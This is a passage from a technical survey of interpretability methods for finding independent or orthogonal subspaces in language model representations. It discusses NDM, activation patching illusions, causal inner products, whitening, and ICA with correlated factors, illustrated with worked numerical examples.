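The remaining five subspaces held information about the current token and the few before it, at slightly different levels of detail. For the name "John", one subspace encoded only that it was a first name, while another encoded the exact name. Both have a recognisable meaning, but they can't be independent, since anyone who knows the exact name also knows that it is a first name. The merging threshold permits a lot of this kind of overlap.

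### Two sources of knowledge

Huang and Hahn also applied NDM to one middle layer in each of two models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-2B. In their prompts, they first stated, for example, that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature, and later had the model complete the same sentence. The model could copy "Literature" from the context or recall "Physics" from training.

They patched the subspaces with representations from two kinds of altered prompt. Replacing both mentions of Planck with an invented person's name should prevent recall but still allow copying. Replacing only the first mention should prevent copying, because the second name no longer matches anything earlier in the text.

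Without patching, Qwen chose the answer from the context about 60% of the time. When the researchers patched one 256-dimensional subspace from the prompts with two invented names, the rate rose to 100%, the same as when they patched the whole representation. Patching that subspace from the other prompts left the rate of recalled answers unchanged. A 64-dimensional subspace showed the reverse pattern and mattered for copying but not for recall. Gemma also had subspaces that mattered mainly for one source of knowledge.

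With PCA, random rotations or groups of original coordinates, a subspace that had a large effect with one kind of prompt tended to have a large effect with the other kind too. Many groups of Qwen's original coordinates were nearly independent even without NDM. Low dependence may therefore not be enough to separate the two functions, although the effects could have come from the groups that were still dependent.

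Nobody has traced the full circuits for this task, so it is unclear what the patched subspaces contribute. Huang and Hahn point out that a subspace might hold the person's identity, which the model needs to look up a fact, or a signal that a name has been repeated, rather than the recalled or copied fact itself. They selected the layer in preliminary experiments and chose the best of several NDM settings. They avoided testing whether NDM could separate a city's country from its continent, because the two have high mutual information and the algorithm might merge them.

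### Can patching create the effect it measures?

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, object that patching a subspace can change the output even if the model doesn't normally use that subspace. Suppose the first coordinate of a representation changes from 0 to 1 between two inputs, but later layers read only the second coordinate, which is 0 for both. Replacing the first input's whole representation with the second's has no effect on the output. But patching only the component along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2 changes the representation by (½, ½) instead of (1, 0). The second coordinate becomes ½, a value it has on neither input, so the output can change.

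The patched direction combines a disconnected direction, which varies but has no effect, with a dormant one, which could have an effect but doesn't vary. The appendix shows that this can also happen in larger subspaces. Adding directions that hardly change with the feature leaves the effect of patching nearly the same.

The objection was aimed at distributed alignment search (DAS). DAS starts from a hypothesis about the variables a model uses and trains a subspace so that patching it changes the output as the hypothesis predicts. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) defend the method in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, arguing that the test for an illusion also rejects directions that both sides consider genuine.

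Their example is a network with three hidden units whose output equals its input x. The first unit copies x but has an output weight of 0. The second is always 0 and has an output weight of 2. The third copies x and has an output weight of 1, so it alone produces the output and is clearly the right unit to patch. Replacing its value for x = 1 with its value for x = 5 changes the output from 1 to 5. The test for an illusion removes the part of the patched direction that doesn't affect the output, then repeats the patch. The output now changes only from 1 to 1.8, a fifth of the original change, so the test would classify the third unit as an illusion.

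Wu and colleagues also question the examples from real models. In the task with Mary and John, the DAS directions in GPT-2's MLP layers produced the intended answer in at most 4.2% of cases, although GPT-2 normally solves 91.6% of cases. They interpret this as DAS failing to find any relevant structure. Their reply shows that the proposed test can reject a genuine direction, but patching part of a representation can still have an effect that replacing all of it does not, as in the diagonal example.

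Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove in *Whose Effect Is It?* that, for small changes, the effects of patching orthogonal parts of a representation add up to the effect of patching the whole. In the diagonal example, patching (1, 1)/√2 changes the second coordinate by ½ and patching (1, −1)/√2 changes it by −½, so the total change is zero. One part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the remaining parts together change the output in the opposite direction.

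Training that rewards a larger effect tends to select such parts. When Qwen2.5-0.5B judged film reviews, patching one DAS direction in its final state changed the output about three times as much as replacing the entire state. Most of the excess disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the training objective, so that it aimed to match the effect of replacing the entire state.

NDM learns R from the representations alone, so the size of the patching effect doesn't influence training. Huang and Hahn add that the diagonal division has very high mutual information, since both of its parts vary with the first coordinate. NDM would therefore select the original axes instead. They also patch the residual stream, as Makelov and colleagues recommend, and check what the subspaces contain.

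Independence gives a good reason to trust patching. If two subspaces are independent, any value of one can occur with any value of the other, so replacing one subspace's value with its value from another input doesn't create an unnatural representation. But NDM's subspaces are only partly independent, and since they were trained on general text, they could be more dependent in the prompts about Mary and John.

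Huang and Hahn used patching results to choose the settings, which could indirectly favor large effects. Comparing each subspace with the whole representation, as Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend, would help detect this. The knowledge-conflict experiment includes that comparison, but it reports its results as a percentage of answers, which can't show any excess once it reaches 100. The published effects for the test with years are all positive, so they give no sign that any subspace pushes the output in the opposite direction.

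### Other ways to learn subspaces

Sparse autoencoders can also learn subspaces instead of single directions. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proposes SASA, an SAE whose dictionary entries are blocks of several directions. Only a fixed number of blocks can be active on each input. A hue circle could then occupy one block, whereas an ordinary SAE might split it among many directions.

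SASA minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the singular values of each block's encoder and decoder combined. This penalty removes unneeded directions from a block, so the block's effective dimension can adapt to the feature. For data from a single feature, the paper proves that a wide enough block can represent the whole feature and that the best solution recovers its subspace.

SASA's objective relies on most blocks being inactive for each input, without measuring dependence between blocks or requiring them to be orthogonal. NDM instead assigns every input a value in every subspace. This seems more natural for a property that every token has, such as position, because SASA would have to use one of its few active blocks for it at every token. SASA's ability to switch blocks off is an advantage for properties that are rarely relevant.

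Another approach, sisPCA, learns one subspace per labelled property (Su, Knowles and Rabadan, 2024, *Disentangling Interpretable Factors with Supervised Independent Subspace Principal Component Analysis*). It rewards dependence between each subspace and its label and penalises dependence between subspaces. It can also reserve a subspace for variation that none of the labels explain.

In one simulation, the data had 20 dimensions and contained three hidden planes: one with two clusters, one with a noisy grid and one with a ring. Given labels for the clusters and the grid, sisPCA recovered the ring in the remaining subspace, but that subspace also contained some information about the clusters. Supervised PCA without the penalty mostly found the grid, which had the largest variance, in all three subspaces. The other tests used biological and medical data, not language models.

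The penalty in this simulation was linear, and Su and colleagues acknowledge that it can reach zero even when the subspaces are dependent. It measures only correlations, so it would not detect the dependence between the sum and difference of two uniform sources. A version with a Gaussian kernel can detect any form of dependence, but its basic implementation takes time proportional to the cube of the number of samples, rather than the square.

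| Method | What it learns from | Treatment of dependence | Must subspaces be orthogonal to one another? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NDM | Representations | Reduces neighbour distances and merges pairs with high mutual information | Yes |
| SASA | Representations | No direct penalty; limits the number of active blocks | No |
| sisPCA | Data and labels | Penalises correlation, or all dependence with a suitable kernel | No |
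| DAS | Effects of patching and a hypothesis about the model's variables | No direct penalty | Depends on how many subspaces it learns together |

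## When are the best subspaces not orthogonal?

NDM rotates a representation and groups the new coordinates, so its subspaces are always orthogonal. Huang and Hahn acknowledge that this may be one reason they could not interpret some of the small subspaces in GPT-2. Independence does not require orthogonality, and a two-dimensional example shows what a method can lose by requiring it.

### Independent sources along oblique directions

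Let s₁ and s₂ be independent sources with variance 1 and writing directions a₁ = (1, 0) and a₂ = (0.8, 0.6). Both directions have length 1, and the angle between them is about 37 degrees. The representation is

x = (s₁ + 0.8s₂, 0.6s₂).

Its covariance matrix C has 1.64 and 0.36 on the diagonal and 0.48 off it. The eigenvalues of C, which are the variances along the PCA axes, are 1.8 and 0.2. The axes point along (3, 1) and (−1, 3), and the readings along them are

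0.95(s₁ + s₂) and 0.32(s₂ − s₁).

PCA therefore returns exactly the scaled sum and difference of the sources. These are uncorrelated, but they are dependent unless both sources are Gaussian.

The reading directions that recover the sources are b₁ = (1, −4/3) and b₂ = (0, 5/3). Each is perpendicular to the other source's writing direction, but the angle between b₁ and b₂ is about 143 degrees.

No rotation of the original coordinates can recover both sources. Projecting onto (0, 1) gives 0.6s₂, which depends only on s₂, but projecting onto the perpendicular direction (1, 0) gives the mixture s₁ + 0.8s₂. If the sources are uniform, the total correlation of these two projections is 0.40 nats. The PCA axes give 0.31 nats, the lowest value for any rotation, while b₁ and b₂ give zero.

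The same limit applies to larger subspaces. We can read a group without interference only if its reading subspace is perpendicular to every other group's writing subspace. If the reading subspaces must also be perpendicular to one another and together span the whole space, we can do this for every group only when the writing subspaces are perpendicular to one another too.

A method like NDM can either leave two oblique groups in separate subspaces that each contain some of the other group, or merge them. In the example, even the best rotation leaves 0.31 nats of mutual information between two one-dimensional parts, or about 0.15 nats per dimension. This is well above the merging threshold of 0.04 that Huang and Hahn used for their small networks, so with that threshold NDM would put both sources in one plane. The plane would be correct, but we would not learn that it contains two independent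 parts.

### Which inner product?

Whitening makes a₁ and a₂ perpendicular. It multiplies the coordinate along the first PCA axis by 0.75 and the coordinate along the second by 2.24, so that both have variance 1. In PCA coordinates, this changes a₁ from (0.95, −0.32) to (0.71, −0.71) and a₂ from (0.95, 0.32) to (0.71, 0.71).

Whitening makes the mixing directions orthogonal for any invertible mixture of uncorrelated sources with variance 1. If A is the mixing matrix, C = AAᵀ is the data covariance and V is the whitening matrix, then (VA)(VA)ᵀ = VCVᵀ = I, so the columns of VA are orthogonal. This is why FastICA can recover oblique directions even though it only rotates whitened data.

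We can change the inner product from v·w to vᵀC⁻¹w instead of changing the coordinates. The vectors a₁ and a₂ are orthogonal under this inner product. The matrix C⁻¹ also converts writing directions into reading directions, since C⁻¹a₁ = b₁ and C⁻¹a₂ = b₂.

Yao, Li and Liu (2026) prove in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that converting a probe into a vector we can add to the representation requires a choice of inner product. If we multiply every representation by an invertible matrix M, an added vector v becomes Mv, while a probe w must become (M⁻¹)ᵀw to give the same readings. They show that the only conversion rule consistent with every such change sends every probe to zero. The difference between probes and added vectors is easy to overlook because software stores both as lists of numbers of the same length.

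Whether an angle is a property of the model also depends on where we measure it. In a transformer's attention layers, the dot product of one token's query vector and another's key vector determines how much information passes between them. We can multiply all the queries by an invertible matrix and all the keys by the inverse of its transpose without changing any query-key dot product. The model's output stays the same, but the angles between queries can change. Yao and colleagues conclude that claims about angles between queries, based on a fixed inner product, describe one set of weights and not the function the model computes. This change of weights doesn't affect the residual stream, so the argument doesn't apply to angles measured there.

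An inner product based on C also depends on the inputs. If a new collection of text changes only the variances of s₁ and s₂, their writing directions stay orthogonal under the new C⁻¹, but the directions are no longer orthogonal if the new text makes s₁ and s₂ correlated.

The choice matters for sparse autoencoders too, because they measure reconstruction error by ordinary Euclidean distance. In experiments with several model architectures, *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* (2025) found that whitening the representations first improved interpretability scores on SAEBench, including sparse probing, but made reconstruction slightly worse. This suggests that the original geometry is not the best one for finding features. But the scores don't measure whether the directions are closer to independent sources, and Chanin's audit gives reason to be careful with some of SAEBench's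 measures. Whitening can also amplify noise. In our example, it enlarges the second PCA axis, and any noise along it, three times as much as the first.

### When dimensions run short

Oblique directions can be harmless when there are as many dimensions as sources, since b₁ and b₂ recover both sources exactly. With fewer dimensions than features, some directions must overlap, and training determines which ones.

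The error caused by an overlap depends on how often the features occur together. For two features 120 degrees apart, as in the first example of superposition, there is no error when only one is active. When both are active with value 1, each readout is ½ instead of 1, so their squared errors add up to ½. The average squared error is therefore half the probability that both are active.

If two features are independently active on 5% of inputs each, they are active together on 0.25% of inputs, and the average squared error is 0.00125. The error would be zero if the features were never active together. Leaving out one of the features would instead give an error of nearly 0.05.

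Overlap becomes riskier when several features share a small space. Huang and Hahn illustrate this with five features in a plane. If their directions are spaced 72 degrees apart and the two features on either side of a third are both active with value 1, their sum points along the third. Projecting the sum onto each feature's direction then gives 0.62 for the inactive third feature and only 0.19 for each active one.

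In their experiments with small networks, the network with two groups of 20 features in 12 dimensions represented the groups in orthogonal subspaces when each group was inactive on a quarter of the inputs. When each was inactive on three quarters, the subspaces were less orthogonal, though features still overlapped less between groups than within them. Both groups were then active on only 1 in 16 inputs, down from 9 in 16, so interference between them mattered less.

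The two groups were independent in both cases, so the angle between their subspaces reflected how often the groups were active together, not whether they were dependent.

In another experiment, four independent groups had 5, 15, 5 and 15 features, and each group was inactive on a quarter of the inputs. Huang and Hahn changed only the number of dimensions.

| Dimensions | Variance left unexplained | Arrangement of the features |
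|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16.6% | The two large groups overlap |
| 12 | 6.6% | The groups are orthogonal |
| 16 | 1.6% | Features within a group also become more orthogonal |

Huang and Hahn attribute the overlap in 10 dimensions to how often the features are active. Each feature in a large group is active on 5% of inputs, versus 15% for each feature in a small group, so errors in the large groups' features are less common.

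Overlapping subspaces are a more serious problem than oblique ones. If two planes are oblique but share only the origin, a linear readout can still separate their contents. If they share a direction, a value along it could come from either group, and no linear readout can determine which. Whitening doesn't help, and we need further information to separate them, such as knowing that few features are active at once.

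GPT-2's residual stream can hold at most 768 orthogonal feature directions, but far more if they only have to be nearly orthogonal. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) shows that the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, even if a linear readout must recover each feature. The paper also proves a gap between the limits for linear and nonlinear decoding.

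There is some evidence that trained networks have interpretable directions that aren't orthogonal. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) compared ways of finding directions in a 256-neuron layer of an image classifier. Each direction's score was the similarity of the five images with the largest readings along it. K-means, which clusters representations and uses the cluster centres as directions, scored higher than single neurons, PCA, ICA and a sparse autoencoder. It did equally well with 128, 256 and 512 directions, and 512 directions can't all be orthogonal in a 256-dimensional space.

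However, this score favours K-means. A cluster contains inputs with similar representations, so the images with the largest readings along its centre are likely to look alike. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of orthogonality, since ICA scored lower even though it can find non-orthogonal directions.

Real language models may also arrange their features differently from the small networks. In sparse autoencoder dictionaries, groups of features that are often active together tend to lie closer to one another than chance would predict, whereas in the small networks frequent co-occurrence pushed groups towards right angles. The groups in the small networks were independent, but many features of text are dependent. For example, a passage with one mathematical term is likely to contain others. The overlap in real models may therefore reflect dependence as well as a shortage of dimensions.

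### The causal inner product

Another approach is to decide first which concepts should be orthogonal, then look for an inner product that makes them so. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) do this in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* for the last step of a language model, where the model turns a context into probabilities for the next word.

The model computes a vector λ(x) for the context x and has an output vector γ(y) for each word y. The probability of y is proportional to exp(λ(x)·γ(y)), so the log odds of "queen" against "king" are

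λ(x)·(γ(queen) − γ(king)).

A concept, in their sense, is something that can change while everything else stays the same, such as the change from male to female. If it has a linear representation, the differences γ(queen) − γ(king), γ(woman) − γ(man) and so on all point in the same direction, γ_W. This is a reading direction for contexts, since we can use its inner product with λ(x) to see whether the female or the male word is more likely. The corresponding writing direction is a second vector, λ_W, which we can add to λ(x) to make the female word more likely without affecting other concepts.

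Park and colleagues call two concepts causally separable if every combination of their values exists. Gender and the choice between English and French are separable, as "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" show. The change from English to French and the change from English to Russian are not, because a word can't make both changes at once. For separable concepts W and Z,

λ_W·γ_W > 0 and λ_W·γ_Z = 0.

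This is the same relation as between the a's and b's in the oblique example. It doesn't require γ_W and γ_Z to be orthogonal, and we have no reason to expect training to make them orthogonal, because we can multiply all the output vectors by an invertible matrix and all the context vectors by the inverse of its transpose without changing any probability.

A causal inner product is one that makes γ_W and γ_Z orthogonal for every pair of separable concepts:

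γ_WᵀMγ_Z = 0,

where M is a symmetric, positive definite matrix. It follows that Mγ_W points along λ_W. Its inner product with γ_W is positive and its inner product with every separable γ_Z is zero, and if there are enough such concepts, only one direction meets both conditions. A causal inner product therefore turns reading directions into writing directions.

To find M, Park and colleagues consider words chosen uniformly at random from the vocabulary. They assume that learning the value of one concept for such a word tells us nothing about the value of a separable one, although their proof needs only zero correlation. They then use

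M = Cov(γ)⁻¹,

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the output vectors. This is whitening again. If we treat the output vectors as the data, γ_W is the writing direction and λ_W the reading direction, and the formula λ_W = Cov(γ)⁻¹γ_W matches C⁻¹a₁ = b₁.

The derivation requires several assumptions:

- A causal inner product exists.
- There are as many mutually separable concepts as dimensions, and their directions span the space. For the version of LLaMA-2 that they studied, this means 4,096 concepts.
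- Separable concepts are uncorrelated over the vocabulary. They may still be correlated in ordinary text, where common words count more.
- The output word determines the value of the concept.

Even then, M isn't unique, because orthogonality in d dimensions gives only d(d − 1)/2 equations, while a symmetric matrix has d(d + 1)/2 unknown entries. The remaining d free numbers determine the relative scales of the concepts. Park and colleagues set them all to 1 and admit that they have no principle for this choice. The choice affects the angles between concepts that are not separable, but not which of the basis concepts are orthogonal to one another.

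*Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) raises two further problems. Some concepts, such as truthfulness, have no natural word pairs, and one pair can fit several concepts. For example, "king" and "queen" differ in gender but also as playing cards.

Park and colleagues estimated directions for 27 concepts in LLaMA-2, using between 4 and 63 word pairs for each. For every concept except the relation between a thing and its parts, pairs left out of the estimate aligned with the direction much better than random pairs did. Most pairs of concepts were nearly orthogonal under the causal inner product.

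Most separable concepts in LLaMA-2 were also nearly orthogonal under the Euclidean inner product, but the causal inner product still did better. The direction from common to rare words, for example, had large Euclidean inner products with many separable concepts but much smaller causal ones. In Gemma 2B, the Euclidean inner product did not capture the concepts' meanings at all, while the causal one still did.

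*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) offers one explanation for the LLaMA-2 result. If λ_W and γ_W point in roughly the same direction for each concept, then λ_W·γ_Z = 0 implies that γ_W and γ_Z are nearly orthogonal. The paper argues that training often produces this alignment, but says the conditions can fail in real models.

### When everything looks orthogonal

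Near-orthogonality is weak evidence when almost any two directions would be nearly orthogonal. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, make this objection to Park and colleagues and to a later paper by Park, *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*. The later paper extends the approach to concepts without a natural opposite, such as being an animal, and to hierarchies of more than 900 concepts.

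Golechha and colleagues ran the later paper's code on meaningless categories, including one with words such as "toaster", "penguin" and "submarine". These categories were as close to orthogonal as the real ones, and replacing the trained output vectors with random ones gave a similar result. Random directions in a high-dimensional space are usually almost perpendicular. In d dimensions, the cosine between two of them has a standard deviation of 1/√d, which is about 0.016 for 4,096 dimensions. Whitening also pushes the word vectors apart, and if there were no more words than dimensions, it could make them all exactly orthogonal.

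Words for joy were also nearly orthogonal to the direction for sadness. Golechha and colleagues had expected opposites to have negative inner products, and they argue that a transformation that hides this opposition is poorly suited to studying models. But the result makes sense if orthogonality here means zero correlation over the vocabulary. If joy words and sadness words each make up one word in 1,000 and never overlap, the correlation between the two categories is only about −0.001, because almost every word belongs to neither. We therefore can't use the causal inner product to determine whether two rare categories are opposites or unrelated.

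The objection means that the exceptions to orthogonality are more informative than the many values near zero. In LLaMA-2, for example, the direction from English to French had a large causal inner product with the directions from French to German and from French to Spanish, but was nearly orthogonal to the one from German to Spanish. The objection doesn't undermine the finding that left-out word pairs share a direction, because Park and colleagues compared those pairs with random ones.

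Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026) examined such exceptions systematically in *When Language Representations Interact*. They estimated directions for all 28 pairs of eight Germanic and Romance languages in Qwen3-4B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. They acknowledge that whitening alone can produce near-orthogonality, so they looked at which directions still overlapped. Most directions for language pairs with no language in common were nearly orthogonal, and the remaining overlap followed known similarities between languages.

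Some of this overlap is unavoidable. Of the 378 pairs of the 28 directions, 168 have a language in common. Even if each language had its own vector, and these vectors were orthogonal and equally long, two such directions would have an absolute cosine of ½. The overlap between directions with no language in common is more interesting, but related languages share many spellings, so the same token may appear in several word lists and create an overlap by itself. Marinov and colleagues think that word-level effects are not the whole explanation, because the pattern was consistent across models. Repeating the analysis with random output vectors and the same word lists would test this, since any overlap due to shared tokens would remain.

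They also found that the languages in each family formed a simplex, with one language at each corner. For the four Germanic languages, this is a tetrahedron. But Golechha and colleagues also obtained simplices from their meaningless categories, so the shape alone is only weak evidence of how a model represents language families.

### Orthogonal directions that still interact

To change x without affecting a feature, we have to move perpendicular to the feature's reading direction. Moving exactly perpendicular to its writing direction isn't enough. In the oblique example, the vector (0, 1) is perpendicular to s₁'s writing direction, but adding it to x lowers the reading of s₁ by 4/3 because it isn't perpendicular to the reading direction b₁.

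Removing a direction causes a similar problem. If we set the part of x along a₁ to zero, we are left with (0, 0.6s₂). The reading along b₁ is then −0.8s₂, which depends on the second source instead of the first. To remove s₁ without changing the contribution of s₂, we must use both a₁ and b₁. Subtracting a₁(b₁·x) from x leaves only a₂s₂.

At the last step of a language model, these rules are enough to protect the log odds between two words, because those log odds are a linear function of λ(x). When Park and colleagues added the direction from male to female to contexts in which "king" was the expected next word, the log odds of "queen" against "king" rose, while those of "King" against "king" stayed about the same. However, Marinov and colleagues found that adding their language directions gave only limited control over the generated text, even though it shifted the log odds for many concepts.

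In earlier layers, the model still has nonlinear computations to perform, and these can combine orthogonal directions that initially have no effect on each other. For example, many models repeatedly normalise the representation by rescaling it to a standard length. Dividing (1, 1) by its length makes both entries 0.71. If we raise the first entry to 3 before dividing and leave the second at 1, the second entry becomes 0.32 instead.

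We therefore need a separate condition for interventions. We can call two directions representationally independent if changing the representation along either one leaves the reading along the other unchanged at every later layer. Whether this holds depends on the rest of the network, so we can't establish it from the angle between the directions or from the distribution of representations at one layer.

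Statistical independence at every layer wouldn't be enough either. Let p and q be independent random signs, +1 or −1, along two orthogonal directions. The next layer keeps p and replaces q with |p + q| − 1, which a network can compute with two units that set negative values to zero. This equals the product pq, since it is 1 when the signs agree and −1 when they differ. As in the earlier example with three signs, the product is independent of p, so the two readings are independent in both layers. But reversing the sign of p in the first layer reverses the sign of the second reading in the next layer on every input.

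## What happens when the underlying factors are dependent?

FastICA could recover the oblique directions in the last section because the sources were uncorrelated. If the sources are correlated, no method that makes its outputs uncorrelated can recover both of them, regardless of the mixing matrix or the amount of data.

The size of the error depends on the correlation. Let s₁ and s₂ have variance 1 and correlation 0.6. If one output equals s₁, the only uncorrelated partner, up to sign and scale, is s₂ − 0.6s₁. If we spread the error equally, the closest uncorrelated outputs are

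y₁ = 1.19s₁ − 0.40s₂ and y₂ = 1.19s₂ − 0.40s₁.

Each output has a correlation of 0.95 with its own source and 0.32 with the other. For sources with a correlation of 0.1, these figures would be 0.999 and 0.05, so a weak correlation need not do much harm. But ICA chooses its rotation to maximize non-Gaussianity, and this can produce outputs much further from the sources.

Suppose now that, in the proposed test with British spelling and sport, 40% of documents combine British spelling with sport, 40% combine American spelling with another subject, and the other two combinations make up 10% each. If a model represents each property with the values +1 and −1, the two properties have a correlation of 0.6. Their sum and difference are uncorrelated, so a method that whitens the data can return the sum and difference, but it can't return spelling and sport.

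### Correlation against non-Gaussianity

A method that minimised total correlation without whitening would be free to keep some correlation. To see when it would, we can split total correlation into parts. Let G(yᵢ) be the negentropy of one output, as before, and let G(y) be the same quantity for the whole vector: the entropy of a Gaussian vector with the same covariance matrix, minus the entropy of y. A Gaussian variable with variance σᵢ² has entropy ½ log(2πeσᵢ²), and a Gaussian vector with n entries and covariance matrix Σ has entropy (n/2) log(2πe) + ½ log det Σ. If we substitute these into the definition of total correlation, the constants cancel and we get

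total correlation = C(y) + G(y) − [G(y₁) + … + G(yₙ)],

where C(y) = ½(log σ₁² + … + log σₙ² − log det Σ). This correlation term is the total correlation that the outputs would have if they were Gaussian, and it is zero exactly when they are uncorrelated.

*Dependence, Correlation and Gaussianity in Independent Component Analysis* (Cardoso, 2003) derives this result to avoid a "somewhat arbitrary decorrelation constraint". An invertible linear map changes the entropy of y and that of the matching Gaussian by the same amount, so the joint non-Gaussianity G(y) is the same for every choice of outputs. Minimising total correlation therefore means minimising the correlation term minus the sum of the separate non-Gaussianities, with equal weight on each. *Independent component analysis in the light of Information Geometry* (Cardoso, 2022) describes whitening as putting infinite weight on the correlation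 term.

For two outputs with correlation ρ, the correlation term is −½ log(1 − ρ²). It is only 0.005 nats for a correlation of 0.1 and 0.047 nats for 0.3, so a small gain in the non-Gaussianity of the separate outputs can outweigh a small correlation. The table applies the identity to spelling and sport. We add a little independent Gaussian noise to each property to keep the entropies finite, and the values are the limits as this noise shrinks to zero.

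| Outputs | Correlation term | Joint minus separate non-Gaussianity | Total correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling and sport | 0.223 | −0.030 | 0.193 |
| Their sum and difference | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

The true properties have the lowest total correlation of any pair of linear outputs, even though they are correlated. Among uncorrelated pairs, the sum and difference have the lowest total correlation, so an ideal ICA algorithm would return them after whitening.

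Dropping the whitening step doesn't always work, though. If the correlation between spelling and sport is above about 0.78, their sum and difference are less dependent than the properties themselves, so minimising total correlation also gives the wrong answer. *Simultaneous Estimation of Non-Gaussian Components and their Correlation Structure* (Sasaki, Gutmann and colleagues, 2015) proposes estimating the components and the dependence between them together, instead of trying to remove the dependence.

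### What models learn from correlated data

Variational autoencoders have a similar problem because their usual prior makes the entries of the code independent. *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager and colleagues, 2020) proves that if the true factors are dependent, a model with such a prior can match the data distribution perfectly only if its code is entangled. The paper's example is a dataset of people, in which foot length and height are correlated. A decoder with one independent coordinate for each would generate too many tall people with small feet, so a model can fit the data better by using one coordinate for overall size.

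They trained 4,260 models, many with the six methods Locatello and his co-authors had tested, and introduced correlations between chosen pairs of factors. In Shapes3D, they correlated an object's size with the viewing angle. When the correlation was strong, one coordinate of the code typically followed the trend the two factors shared and another followed deviations from it, much like the sum and difference above.

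They also scored how hard it was to separate two factors in the code. At the strongest correlation, size and angle had an entanglement score of 0.38, compared with a median of 0.09 for the other pairs. The score fell to 0.26 and then 0.13 as they weakened the correlation, and to 0.08 without it. The effect was much smaller in two other datasets, where the correlated pairs scored 0.17 and 0.20 at the strongest correlation, compared with medians of 0.13 and 0.16 for the other pairs.

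The models still encoded both factors. Träuble and colleagues examined one model closely and found that it could reconstruct combinations of size and angle that were absent from its training data. A linear regression on the two entangled coordinates, using only 100 labelled images, reduced the average score from 0.38 to 0.17. Training had often found the right plane without aligning the coordinates with the individual factors.

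Sparse autoencoders don't require uncorrelated features, but dependence can distort their dictionaries in at least two ways. The first is absorption, which can occur when one feature implies another, as "lion" implies "begins with L". Let a and b be perpendicular vectors of length 1 for "begins with L" and "lion", so that the representation of the word is a + b. Two dictionary entries along a and b need values that add up to 2, while a single entry of length 1 along a + b needs a value of only about 1.41. A penalty on the sum of the values therefore favours a "lion" entry that also contains the first letter. The entry labelled "begins with L" can then stay inactive on "lion", even though the word begins with L.

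*A is for Absorption* (2024) measured absorption in the Gemma Scope SAEs, using features for the first letters of words. Wider and sparser SAEs had higher absorption rates. The paper also studied feature splitting, where a larger SAE divides a feature among several entries. It detected splitting by checking whether a classifier improved sharply when given one more entry. Adding a second entry sharply improved the classifier for L but hardly changed the one for N.

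The second distortion, hedging, arises when the dictionary has too few entries. Suppose it has an entry for feature A but none for B, and this entry has the value 1 whenever A is present. The decoder also adds a constant vector to every reconstruction. The direction that minimises the squared error is then

a + [P(B | A) − P(B | not A)]b.

If B occurs on half of the inputs with A and a tenth of those without it, the dictionary entry for A points along a + 0.4b. If A and B are independent, the b term vanishes and the direction is correct. Giving B its own entry removes this error, but the results on absorption suggest that simply widening the dictionary can cause absorption instead.

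### Factors that are independent given the text

Factors that are dependent across the data can sometimes still be divided cleanly into subspaces. A language model predicts the next token from the text so far, so the relevant condition for prediction is that the factors are independent given that text.

Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) study this in *Transformers learn factored representations*, using data from several hidden processes that run in parallel. At each step, every process changes its hidden state and emits a sub-token, and the sub-tokens are combined into a single token in the data. The best possible prediction depends only on beliefs, which are the probabilities of the hidden states given the tokens so far.

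A joint representation of these beliefs has a probability for every combination of hidden states. With five processes of three states each, there are 3⁵ = 243 combinations, and since the probabilities must add to 1, they vary in 242 dimensions. A factored representation has separate probabilities for each process, which vary in two dimensions per process, or ten in total.

The factored representation loses no information if the joint belief is always the product of the separate beliefs. Suppose two processes have two states each, and the probabilities of their first states are 0.9 and 0.3. If the beliefs are independent, the four combinations have probabilities 0.27, 0.63, 0.03 and 0.07, all of which can be computed from 0.9 and 0.3.

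We can check that this stays true as new tokens arrive. Let p₁(i) and p₂(j) be the current beliefs about the two processes. Suppose the probability of observing token x while the first process moves from state i to i′ and the second from j to j′ is a product, T₁(i, i′)T₂(j, j′), where both factors may depend on x. The new joint belief is then proportional to

[Σᵢ p₁(i)T₁(i, i′)] × [Σⱼ p₂(j)T₂(j, j′)].

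This is again a product, so each belief can be updated without using the other. If the beliefs start as a product, they remain a product after any sequence of tokens. Shai and colleagues use this to prove that a linear map can place the separate beliefs in orthogonal subspaces without losing information. The theorem does not establish whether training finds such a representation, which only an experiment can test.

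They trained a transformer similar to GPT-2, with 4 layers and a 120-dimensional residual stream, on five independent processes. Three of the processes had three hidden states each, and the other two could not be described with finitely many hidden states. Beliefs about each process varied in two dimensions. The transformer received each of the 432 combinations of sub-tokens, one from each process, as an arbitrary integer, with nothing to indicate which combinations shared a sub-token.

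After training, linear regression recovered all five sets of beliefs from the residual stream, and 11 dimensions explained 95% of its variance. The joint representation would need 135 of its 242 dimensions to explain the same share of its variance. However, the residual stream had only 120 dimensions, too few for the full joint representation. Shai and colleagues found the same preference in models with up to 480 dimensions, which is more informative because the largest of these had room for it.

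Shai and colleagues found the subspace for each process by varying its sub-tokens while holding the other four sequences fixed, then applying PCA to the resulting changes. The five subspaces needed 14 dimensions when counted separately and 12 when combined, which shows that they share few directions. Shai and colleagues take this as a sign of approximate orthogonality, but the count doesn't establish that, because two lines 37 degrees apart need two dimensions whether counted separately or together, just as perpendicular lines do.

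Their other measure does test orthogonality. It is the average squared cosine of the angles between two subspaces, which is 0 for orthogonal subspaces and 0.64 for the two lines. During training it fell markedly for all ten pairs of processes, though only within the first two principal components of each. Each process's beliefs vary in two dimensions, so we would expect to find them in those components.

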